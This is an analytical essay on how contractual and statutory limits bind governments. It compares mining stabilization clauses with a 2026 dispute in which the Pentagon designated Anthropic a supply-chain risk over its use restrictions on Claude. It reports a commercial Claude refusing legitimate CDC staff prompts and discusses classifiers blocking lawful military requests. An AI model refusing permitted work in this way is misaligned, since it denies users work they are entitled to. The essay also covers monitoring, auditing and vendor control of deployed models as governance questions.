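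The evidence on outright seizure is closer to Vernon's view. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, compared countries year by year from 1960 to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions put few limits on the ruler. Part of the explanation is that a government that seizes an oil field during a boom gets the money immediately, while the losses from poorer management and lower investment come later. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why Do Leaders Nationalize the Oil Industry?*, also found that high prices and undemocratic government made nationalization more likely, and that leaders tended to nationalize after others had done so.

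These results depend heavily on the 1970s, when oil prices rose, former colonies asserted control over their resources, and producers learned from one another, so the effect of prices is hard to separate from the other two. The studies also do not measure whether stabilization clauses helped, which is easier to see in individual disputes.

### Zambia, Ecuador and Tanzania

Zambia sold its state copper mines mainly in the late 1990s, when copper was cheap and the mines were losing money. The government signed agreements with the buyers, typically setting a royalty of 0.6% and promising stable taxes for 15 to 20 years. Between 2002 and 2006 the copper price roughly quadrupled. Michael Sata ran for president in 2006 on a promise to get more from foreign mine owners. He lost, but did well in the mining towns.

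In 2008 Zambia's government, under President Levy Mwanawasa, raised the royalty to 3% and the tax on mining profits to 30%, and added a windfall tax that took up to 75% of revenue above certain copper prices. A new mining act removed the legal force of the stability agreements, and the companies threatened legal action. The copper price then fell by more than half within months, and in 2009 Zambia withdrew the windfall tax but kept the higher royalty.

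The agreements gave the companies a legal claim to bargain with, but the collapse in prices probably did more to end the windfall tax. The royalty is a better test of the promise, because Zambia could still afford to keep its promise on the royalty and chose not to.

Ecuador's government raised its windfall levy on oil to 99% after Rafael Correa became president, and did not make the correction that a clause in the companies' contracts required. Several companies, including Repsol of Spain, negotiated and accepted new contracts in 2010 that paid them a fixed fee per barrel. Burlington and Perenco held out, lost their fields and eventually won damages in the arbitrations described earlier. The clause was therefore most valuable to companies that were prepared to leave, because those that wanted to stay had to replace the old contract, including the clause, with one the government preferred.

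Tanzania used measures outside the contract to put pressure on Acacia Mining, the country's largest gold producer. In March 2017 President John Magufuli's government banned exports of unrefined mineral concentrate, the source of about 30% of Acacia's revenue. In July the tax authority sent Acacia, whose revenue was about $1 billion a year, a bill for $190 billion.

Parliament also passed laws that raised royalties, gave the state at least 16% of mining companies, and let legislators order the renegotiation of "unconscionable" terms in contracts already signed. If the parties could not agree, those terms would lapse. Acacia had stability agreements for its mines and began arbitration. But its majority owner, the Canadian company Barrick, negotiated with Tanzania directly, bought out Acacia's other shareholders in 2019 and settled. Tanzania got $300 million, a 16% stake in the mines and a half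 share of their future economic benefits. In return, it lifted the export ban and let Barrick keep a right to international arbitration.

Acacia's stability agreements gave Barrick claims it could drop in return for a settlement, but they did not preserve the old terms. Gold was well below its 2011 peak at the time, so a state can reopen a deal without a price boom. The export ban and tax bill made refusing to renegotiate far more expensive than losing the disputed terms.

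### The demand to Anthropic

Anthropic signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Six months later, the same administration changed its policy when Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

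The two sides had been negotiating for some time and had also disagreed about the existing terms. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the prohibitions covered Claude's use in an overseas military operation then under way. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

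On the 27th, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that day. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

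Canceling the contracts was an ordinary way for a customer to end a disagreement over terms, but the supply-chain designations were unusual. Hegseth formally made them on 3 March under two statutes. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers Defense Department contracts, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency exclude a technology supplier and stop other contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. The legal publication Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers. It concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and covered only contracts with the intelligence agencies.

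On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. That requirement fits poorly with a claim of urgent danger, but a customer can distrust a supplier and still need time to replace it. The delay is therefore better evidence of the department's dependence on Claude than of bad faith.

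The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude "as a direct part of" contracts with the department. Anthropic still told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as customers canceled, while the original agreement was worth at most $200 million. Like Acacia, Anthropic had more to lose from the state's other powers than from losing the contract in dispute.

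### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review an exclusion under the 2018 act. It challenged the other measures before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who blocked them in March while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her main reason, that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

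At a later hearing, Justice Department lawyers answered that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot inspect one as it would inspect hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On this argument, the military has to trust the company that made the model, and Anthropic's refusal had destroyed that trust.

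On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and made the order permanent. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, Lin wrote in a passage quoted by the Daily Journal. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it notice and a chance to respond before acting.

Lin also held that § 3252 did not authorize the designation. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the statute targets dangers such as sabotage and malicious changes to military systems. In Lin's view, a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description. The record showed that both of Anthropic's restrictions were contractual. Once Claude was on the department's systems, the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used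 the model.

The breadth of the government's response strengthens the finding of retaliation. Concern about Claude in military operations might explain why the Pentagon stopped using it, but not why civilian agencies had to stop or why an aircraft parts maker should not use it for accounting.

But the ruling did not preserve the restrictions, because Lin's final order expressly left the Pentagon free to move to another vendor by lawful means. Anthropic had never disputed this, and Amodei had said in February that choosing contractors was the department's prerogative. Even with a complete victory in court, Anthropic would have kept its reputation and its other customers but would not have had a Pentagon contract containing the two prohibitions.

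Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works for a think tank close to the administration and had filed a brief on the administration's side in Washington. The concern is fair when a commander is about to rely on a model in an operation, but it is a better reason to choose another model than to tell defense contractors to cut all ties with the vendor.

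### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit in Washington was less sympathetic. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

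Much of the case depended on the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk as the risk that a person "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered product, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that this language was about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority rejected that argument, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under this reading, the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

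On that reading, the majority had some factual support. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. The dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

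Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same list of verbs as describing subversive acts that "nefarious actors" carry out by deception. She found support for this reading in the statute's history. She warned that under the majority's approach, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

The statutory text partly supports both sides. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others do not require malice. However, "sabotage" is inherently hostile, and readers usually take a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" to cover things like those listed before it. The majority's definitions are also hard to limit. Under them, a software company that stops a customer from adding more users than its license allows is controlling a product and declining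 to allow its use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading is better, but by less than critics of the ruling suggest.

The term Hegseth demanded also did not match the risk the majority described. If the danger was that Claude's training might make it refuse an order, a promise by Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" would not have retrained it. The government could reply that Hegseth's January order asked for both models without such constraints and new contract language. It could also argue that a company's refusal to sign was evidence of how it might train later versions. The second argument is plausible, but it makes the vendor's attitude part of the risk, which is hard to reconcile with a test that ignores why the vendor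 acts.

The act also requires an agency to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The department's position on this requirement is easier to defend than Lin's remark about simply not using Claude suggests. Contractors had built Claude into systems they supplied to the military, such as Palantir's Maven, and ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have removed it from those systems. The department might instead have asked each contractor to replace Claude, although that would have taken longer and depended on the terms of many separate contracts.

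The majority and Lin disagreed most directly about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) excerpts the majority's timeline. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it the 2025 agreement. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and the department kept negotiating. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas accepted that Hegseth's announcement had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but found that the complaint was in substance about the contract.

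This argument is good for the exclusion from military systems but weaker for the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which were before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit. The two courts could therefore both be right about some of the measures, but they cannot both be right about whether Hegseth's two determinations on 3 March were unlawful retaliation for the same refusal.

They also differed on notice. The 2018 act normally entitles a supplier to respond before an agency excludes it, but lets the agency delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Anthropic learned of the decision by email on 4 March, a day after Hegseth made it. The majority thought prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough. The department did not send Anthropic its decision on reconsideration until early June, when staff were halfway through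 the removal period. With a delay like that, a vendor can lose the customer before it wins its challenge.

### After the rulings

The exclusion under the 2018 act remained in force after September, so Anthropic's victory in San Francisco did not allow Claude back into the Pentagon. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the department's chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month. The 180-day deadline passed on 2 September. Even with that deadline and a determined Secretary, the replacement took about seven months from the February announcement.

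On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the request. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's findings make a rehearing more likely than usual.

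The two sides have not announced a settlement, and it is unconfirmed whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude under GSA's discount agreement, so the break is mainly with the Pentagon.

If the September ruling stands, every vendor with a use restriction faces a conflict. Earlier parts of the law favor clear promises that the vendor can enforce, but on the majority's reading, a clear restriction and a vendor ready to enforce it can also be evidence of a supply-chain risk. A vague restriction that follows department policy, like OpenAI's sentence on human control, is less likely to be used as such evidence because it gives the vendor less to enforce.

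### What the rivals changed

Anthropic's refusal would have hurt the Pentagon more if no comparable company had been willing to take its place. OpenAI's agreement gave Hegseth an alternative on the day of the deadline. OpenAI's models could not replace Claude immediately, but both sides now knew that the Pentagon's dependence on Claude would end.

By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for classified work. Their full terms are not public, but after the January order most of the companies likely accepted some version of "any lawful use". Each new supplier reduced what the department stood to lose from Anthropic's absence. It also weakened each company's bargaining position, since each would know that the department had seven others to choose from.

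A rival can have this effect even if it keeps some limits. Within days of its first agreement, OpenAI obtained an amendment against deliberate domestic surveillance, which overlaps with one of the two restrictions the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's wording easier to accept because it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". Or Anthropic's public refusal may have made some assurance on surveillance politically useful to the Pentagon. In either case, the restriction was easier to obtain because the Pentagon did not regard it as a challenge to its authority.

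Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but this did not change what their employers were willing to sell. If every leading vendor had independently kept the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon would still have been bound by them after replacing Anthropic. Vendors that agreed with each other to insist on a term would risk breaking antitrust law, so a common position is more likely to come from legislation or from companies independently making similar decisions.

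### Whose leverage decays

Vernon's investor is strongest before it builds the mine. An AI vendor's position can improve after it delivers the model, because the customer's staff learn to use it and other contractors build it into their systems. The comparison looks like this:

| Stage | Mine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The company can invest elsewhere, so the state offers good terms | The department can choose among vendors, unless one model is clearly ahead |
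| After delivery | The state gains, because the mine cannot move | The vendor gains, because the department's work depends on the model |
| When a substitute arrives | The state can change the operator and keep the mine | The department can change the model and keep the systems around it |

The vendor's advantage in the second stage can disappear quickly. Suppose doing without a model would cost a department $10 million a month in delayed work, and a replacement would take six months to install. If the vendor could withdraw immediately, its withdrawal would cost the department $60 million. Once the department has moved 90% of the work and needs one more month to finish, withdrawal would cost it about $1 million. In Anthropic's case, the first figure would correspond to its position in early 2026 and the second to its position in September.

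A vendor may be unable to use this leverage even at its peak. If the department holds a copy of the model on its own network, the vendor cannot switch it off. The vendor can stop sending updates, and the old copy will lose much of its value because models improve quickly, but that takes months. The government might also try to force the vendor to supply the model.

Anthropic chose not to use the threat of withdrawal as leverage. Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took. This was sensible during a war, because a sudden withdrawal could have endangered soldiers and would have confirmed what Hegseth said about the company. But it also let the Pentagon replace Claude at its own pace without fearing an interruption. A vendor that does not intend to interrupt a military operation has to secure the terms it wants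 before the customer starts looking for a substitute.

The state's leverage also departs from Vernon's pattern, because it does not depend on sunk investment. Anthropic had no mine for the Pentagon to seize, and it could sell the same model to other customers. But many of those customers also worked for the government, so the designation affected them at once, regardless of how much Anthropic had spent on the Pentagon's work. The state can apply this kind of pressure at any point in a contract. A vendor can reduce it by earning more of its revenue from businesses with no defense work, and courts can reduce it too, as Lin did by striking down the order to contractors.

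The department's advantage from having many suppliers could also fade. If one supplier's model again moves well ahead of the others, or if the department builds so much around one supplier that switching would take years, that supplier will be in the position Anthropic held at the start of 2026. That would be the best time for it to ask for a use restriction, in a contract long enough to outlast its lead.

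## What a vendor gets when the restriction is broken

Suppose a vendor with that much leverage gets the wording it wants. The department promises not to use the model to engage any target unless a person has approved that engagement, and it accepts the risk of any change in law. Ten months later, a unit lets the model choose and attack targets on its own. Suppose also that a court would enforce the promise and find that the unit broke it.

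The vendor could claim money, though probably not much. It would be unlikely to get a court order making the unit stop, and it might have to keep the model running while it argued its case.

### Why the remedy is money

Dorsey & Whitney's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025) explains that the Tucker Act, the statute that lets contractors sue the United States, covers only "certain money-damage actions". Most of these actions go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. In United States v. King (1969), a retired army colonel asked that court's predecessor to declare that the army should have retired him for disability. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the predecessor court could not, because it had heard only money claims since Congress created it in 1855.

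Ordinary federal courts generally won't order the government to perform a contract, because they read the Tucker Act as ruling out such orders. Judge Lin could issue an order in Anthropic's favor because the company's claims were about free speech, fair procedure and the Secretary's statutory powers rather than breach of contract.

Vendors with ordinary procurement contracts can sometimes seek a ruling on what the contract means instead of money. Since 1992, the Court of Federal Claims has been able to rule on some nonmonetary disputes under the Contract Disputes Act, once the department's contracting officer has decided them. A vendor that had lost no money could ask for a ruling that "approved that engagement" means a separate approval for each tank. The ruling would make the next breach much harder for officials to defend, though it would not physically stop a unit. A vendor with an other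 transaction agreement would have to negotiate a similar procedure.

### Performing during a dispute

Under an ordinary contract, the vendor first submits its claim to the contracting officer, who works for the customer. It can appeal the officer's decision, but meanwhile the standard disputes clause requires it to "proceed diligently with performance". Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, applies this to Google's work on Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the project. Trope argues that even if Google had had a claim that the Pentagon was in breach, it would probably have breached the contract itself by stopping work. Stopping would also have damaged the performance record that agencies check before awarding contracts. Google kept working and did not seek the follow-on contracts.

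OpenAI says that it could terminate its agreement if the government violated it, "as with any contract". A vendor can generally do this under a commercial contract, but cannot count on being able to under a standard federal one. OpenAI may have negotiated a termination right, though the clauses it published do not include one.

The standard clause covers only disputes "arising under" the contract, which in procurement law means those that another clause already provides a remedy for, such as a price adjustment. A claim that the department broke a promise usually falls outside that phrase, and the traditional rule lets a contractor stop work after a serious breach. But agencies can use a broader version of the clause that covers these claims too, and defense agencies have good reason to do so for systems in military operations. Stopping is also risky, because if a judge later decides that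 the breach was minor, the vendor will be the party that defaulted.

### When the government exceeds a software license

A software vendor may also have a claim for copyright infringement. A license allows copying that would otherwise infringe, so a customer that copies beyond its license may have infringed the copyright as well as breached the contract. A court can order a private infringer to stop, but against the government, 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b) gives the owner only a claim in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation".

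For Bitmanagement, a German software company, this compensation was very small. The US Navy used the company's program to view three-dimensional models of naval bases. In 2013 the Navy began installing it across its network, and eventually put it on more than 429,000 computers. Bitmanagement had allowed this on condition that the Navy use a tracking program, Flexera, to limit how many people ran the company's program at once, but Flexera did not limit them.

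Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost at trial. In 2021 the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that the Navy had a license to copy the program but had broken the license's condition, so the copying was an infringement. The company then claimed $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The trial court awarded $154,400, plus an amount for delay. The Federal Circuit upheld the award on 7 January 2025 (Stark, 2025, *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*). By then the case had taken more than eight years and two rounds of appeals (Wilson, 2025, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*).

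The trial judge had estimated the deal the two sides would have made when the infringement began. The judge counted 597 additional individual users from usage logs, at $200 each, and added 100 licenses for simultaneous use at $350 each. The Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position because Bitmanagement's revenue was falling by about half each year and customers were considering a free alternative. The company argued that the Navy benefited from having the program ready on so many machines, but it never put a figure on that benefit.

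An even larger overuse ended similarly. In 2013 the Pentagon licensed TETRA, 4DD's program for linking medical records, for 64 processor cores and 50 users. A contractor made thousands of unauthorized copies, and the trial court found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users. 4DD sought more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million. In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States*, Judge Hughes (2026) agreed that 4DD's own license prices did not have to determine the award, and held that the government cannot owe punitive damages for infringement.

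The Federal Circuit nevertheless sent the case back, because the trial judge had counted against 4DD the government's later decision to abandon TETRA, which neither side could have foreseen in 2013. The law firm Wiley, in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), thinks the correction could significantly increase the award. Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026) reported in September that 4DD wanted more than that and had asked for a rehearing. Whether the court has ruled on the request is unconfirmed.

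An imaginary sale can reasonably compensate a company whose customer took too many copies, but it is a poor way to compensate a vendor that refused to license its model for unsupervised attacks at any price, because the judge would have to work out a price the vendor would have accepted. Stark quotes an earlier decision under which the government takes "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license".

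An AI vendor might not get even that, because a copyright claim requires copying. A unit that uses a licensed copy for a forbidden purpose might make only temporary copies in a computer's memory, and the trial judge in 4DD's case valued those at nothing. If the model runs on the vendor's cloud, the department might not copy it at all. Making the restriction a condition of the license, as Bitmanagement's tracking requirement was, would help, but the vendor would still need a contract claim.

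### What a forbidden use costs the department

The figures in this example are invented. A vendor charges $10 million a year for a license that forbids attacks without human approval, and $14 million for one without this restriction. A department buys the restricted license and breaks the restriction throughout the year.

Contract damages normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the department had kept its promise, the vendor would have received the same $10 million it did receive, so its lost profit is zero.

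The vendor could instead ask for the price difference of $4 million, arguing that the department took the more expensive license without paying for it. The government would reply, as it did in Bitmanagement's case, that the award should follow actual use. If 2% of the model's work was forbidden, that approach might yield only $80,000. The third possibility is a sum the parties fixed at signing, here $16 million.

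The table assumes that the vendor has a one-in-four chance of discovering and proving the breach.

| Measure of damages | Award if the vendor wins | Average cost to the department | Total with the $10 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| Price difference, by share of use | $80,000 | $20,000 | $10.02 million |
| Full price difference | $4 million | $1 million | $11 million |
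| Agreed sum | $16 million | $4 million | $14 million |

The unrestricted license would have cost the department $14 million. Under the first three measures, the department does better by buying the restricted license and breaking its promise. Even if the vendor were certain to win, an award of the full price difference would only bring the department's total to $14 million, so the department would lose nothing by breaking the promise. To remove the expected gain, an agreed sum has to be at least the price difference divided by the department's chance of losing. That is $16 million if the chance is one in four and $40 million if it is one in ten.

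In practice, the incentive to comply is probably even weaker, because a central Treasury fund usually pays judgments against the United States. Agencies are supposed to reimburse the fund for contract claims, but the money arrives years later and does not come from the commander who decided to skip the approvals. Commanders may still keep the promise because they respect it or fear an inquiry.

### Whether a court would enforce an agreed sum

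The Tucker Act covers "liquidated or unliquidated damages" (GovInfo, *Claims against United States generally; actions involving Tennessee Valley Authority*), so the Court of Federal Claims can award liquidated damages, a sum the parties agree on in advance. But American courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable forecast of the harm and not a penalty.

In most of the federal cases, the government was the party seeking payment. In 1947 the Supreme Court refused to let the government charge a dried-egg supplier that missed an inspection date but had the eggs ready when the government wanted them. In 1996 the Federal Circuit enforced a daily charge against a company that delivered soldiers' field packs late, partly because the harm such delays do to the military is hard to measure. A vendor could make the same argument, because the resignations, lost customers and damaged reputation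 that might follow an unsupervised strike are also hard to price.

The problem with the example's $16 million is that it comes from the odds of getting caught, and a sum chosen to make breaking a promise unattractive is close to the definition of a penalty. A vendor would do better to base its figure on losses it can document before signing. If an earlier controversy had cost it $6 million in canceled orders and $3 million in recruitment, an agreed sum of $9 million would have a good chance in court. But that sum would deter the department only if the vendor had at least a 44% chance of discovering and proving a breach.

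The parties could avoid the penalty rule by calling the payment a surcharge for permission to use the model without human approval. A court would probably enforce that, but the vendor would be selling the permission it wanted to withhold.

### Finding out about a breach

Anthropic would have had little chance of discovering a breach, because it could not see how the Department of War used Claude. The government version of the model has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. But Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything, according to Judge Lin's August opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026).

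A vendor without access has to rely on what it hears, and its questions can be held against it. In his memorandum justifying the supply-chain designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. Michael said he was referring to a comment an Anthropic executive had made to another software company. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

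A contract could make such questions routine by having the department let an auditor with a security clearance inspect the risk scores every quarter and report suspected breaches to both sides. The scores alone would not prove much about human approval, because a prompt does not show whether an officer later approved the strike. The auditor would also need the targeting system's log of who approved each engagement and when.

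4DD's case shows why the contract should also require the department to keep its records. The government had left TETRA's built-in copy monitoring off because it posed a security risk, and had agreed to monitor its own copying. While the two sides were negotiating payment for some of the extra copies, an official ordered staff at a test center to delete the copies there. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' trial opinion in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA* describes officials who tried to hide the infringement by "destroying evidence and misrepresenting their actions". The judge imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions and drew inferences against the government. An AI vendor could ask for a term that treats an approval as never given if its log is missing.

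Secrecy may prevent a court from deciding the case. After the Navy terminated its contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that part of the dispute could not be tried without risking state secrets. It left each side with the money it already had. In a dispute over a use restriction, the vendor would be seeking payment, so the same result would favor the department.

### Safeguards in place of lawsuits

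OpenAI tries to avoid these problems by controlling the system itself. The "safety stack" around its cloud-only deployment includes classifiers, which detect certain kinds of request. Engineers and researchers with security clearances also work with the department. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its red lines.

A technical safeguard that works is worth far more than a damages claim, because it can stop a forbidden use before anyone is hurt. But OpenAI is too confident that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons. It argues that such weapons need a model on the device itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data center could select targets and send their coordinates to drones that are still connected.

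Classifiers are also better at recognizing some uses than others. A request to steer a weapon may be obvious, while a request to summarize 5,000 messages looks much the same whether the senders are foreigners or Americans. Cleared staff could supply the missing context, though secrecy rules may stop them from sharing it with company lawyers who lack clearance. Cleared staff also cannot overrule a commander. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

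Tillipman's question of which term prevails would arise if a classifier refused a lawful request, such as one to rank targets. The published words slightly favor OpenAI, because permission to use a system "for all lawful purposes" is not a promise that the system will do everything lawful. However, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack appears in its description of the agreement, not in the clauses it published. If the signed contract does not include that discretion, the department could argue that a model that refuses lawful work is not the product it bought.

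A careful vendor would define the product to include its safeguards and would block only what the contract already forbids. A block would then enforce the license, and the two terms would conflict only when a classifier made a mistake. Such mistakes can disrupt an agency's work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. The record before Lin contains no sign of bad intent, but a commander in the middle of an operation could not wait for a similar fix.

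Federal policy adds a further risk, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to prevent companies from being able to disable systems that the armed forces depend on. That rule settles who controls a deployed system, which the CFR commentary on the Anthropic dispute separates from what the government may lawfully do with it. A restriction written into the contract but not technically enforced therefore fits the policy best, but it is also the easiest to break without the vendor noticing. A monitor that records uses for a cleared auditor but cannot block them would be a reasonable compromise. It would not prevent the first breach, but it would improve the odds of detecting one, on which the value of agreed damages depends.

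### When an integrator holds the contract

Military users often reach a model through an integrator, a company that builds it into a larger product, as Palantir did with Claude in Maven. According to Lin's opinion, the department's "platform partners" had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If the department itself has not accepted a restriction, a unit that ignores it breaks no promise to the developer.

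A developer may be unable to sue on its license terms even when an integrator's government contract includes them. A federal appeals board held that Avue, a software company that sold through a reseller, could not bring its own claim against the government for breaking its license. The Federal Circuit sent the case back in 2024 because the board had wrongly treated the question as one of jurisdiction, but did not decide whether Avue had an enforceable contract. Wiley's account of the board's ruling, *Board of Contract Appeals Holds That Software Licensor ... Cannot Pursue Claim*, describes another route, in which the prime contractor submits the developer's claim on its behalf.

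An integrator can pass on the developer's claim against the government only if it is willing to accuse its own customer. It must generally also be liable to the developer for the loss. If its contract with the developer frees it from responsibility for what military users do, the government can argue that there is no claim to pass on.

Copyright is more useful here because the owner can sue the government without having a contract with it. Bitmanagement and 4DD both sold through resellers and still sued the United States directly. The government can also be liable for copying that it authorized a contractor to do, as in 4DD's case. But the developer has to show that the forbidden use involved infringement.

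A developer also has little chance to object earlier, when an agency is choosing suppliers. Percipient.ai, which sells AI software, tried to challenge an order by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Federal Circuit held that only actual or prospective bidders can bring such a challenge, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai*.

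The developer's best protection is its own contract with the integrator. Ordinary commercial law governs that contract, so a court can award lost profits and may order the integrator to stop supplying a forbidden feature. The developer should require the integrator to put the same restriction in its government contract, keep approval logs, and submit the developer's claims when asked. But if the government contract permits any lawful use, the integrator cannot keep a stricter promise to the developer when the department insists on its rights. It would have to break one of the two contracts, probably the developer's, because the department is paying it.

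## Who should set the limits, and whether a statute holds better

Some critics object to contractual locks even when they work. They think a government should be free to change public policy, and a private company should not be able to hold it to an earlier government's choice. Lawyers developed this objection against stabilization clauses long before the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military uses AI.

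### The objection to frozen law

The law professor Robert Howse argued in 2011 that stabilization clauses can block new health, labour and environmental rules. Suppose that in 1990 a state signs a contract freezing the law for a mine for 50 years. Doctors later find that rock dust causes lung disease at levels the 1990 law allows. Parliament lowers the limit for every other mine, but the workers at this one, who did not sign the contract and may not know it exists, can be exposed to dust at the old limit until 2040.

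Shemberg, in a study for the IFC and the UN, treated this as a human rights question. Human rights treaties oblige states to protect people from harm by companies as well as by officials, which often requires new laws. A freezing clause can exempt a company from those laws, and an economic equilibrium clause can make them expensive for the state. If new ventilation costs the mine $30 million and the treasury has to repay it, a poor state may weaken the dust rule or never propose it. The study counted clauses, not abandoned laws, so it is better evidence that the clauses could deter states than that they often do.

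Investors reply, fairly, that a hostile government can use a safety rule to put pressure on one foreign company. Companies and international bodies have therefore tried remedies that distinguish genuine public protection from measures aimed at the investor.

One of the first such promises came from the consortium, led by BP, that built the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline through Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey. Its agreements with the three governments had broad equilibrium clauses. Amnesty International warned in 2003 that these could make Turkey pay compensation for protecting workers and people who lived along the route. That September, the pipeline company signed a human rights undertaking, promising not to use the agreements to claim compensation when a government did what its treaties on human rights, labour, health, safety or the environment reasonably required.

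The undertaking covered treaties in force "from time to time", so its reference to treaties kept up with changes, to the public's benefit. The governments could also enforce their own public-interest laws, as long as these were no stricter than the highest of several benchmarks, including European Union standards. The company kept its claim where laws were stricter than that. It could make the undertaking on its own, without renegotiating the agreements, because a party can always give up part of its own protection.

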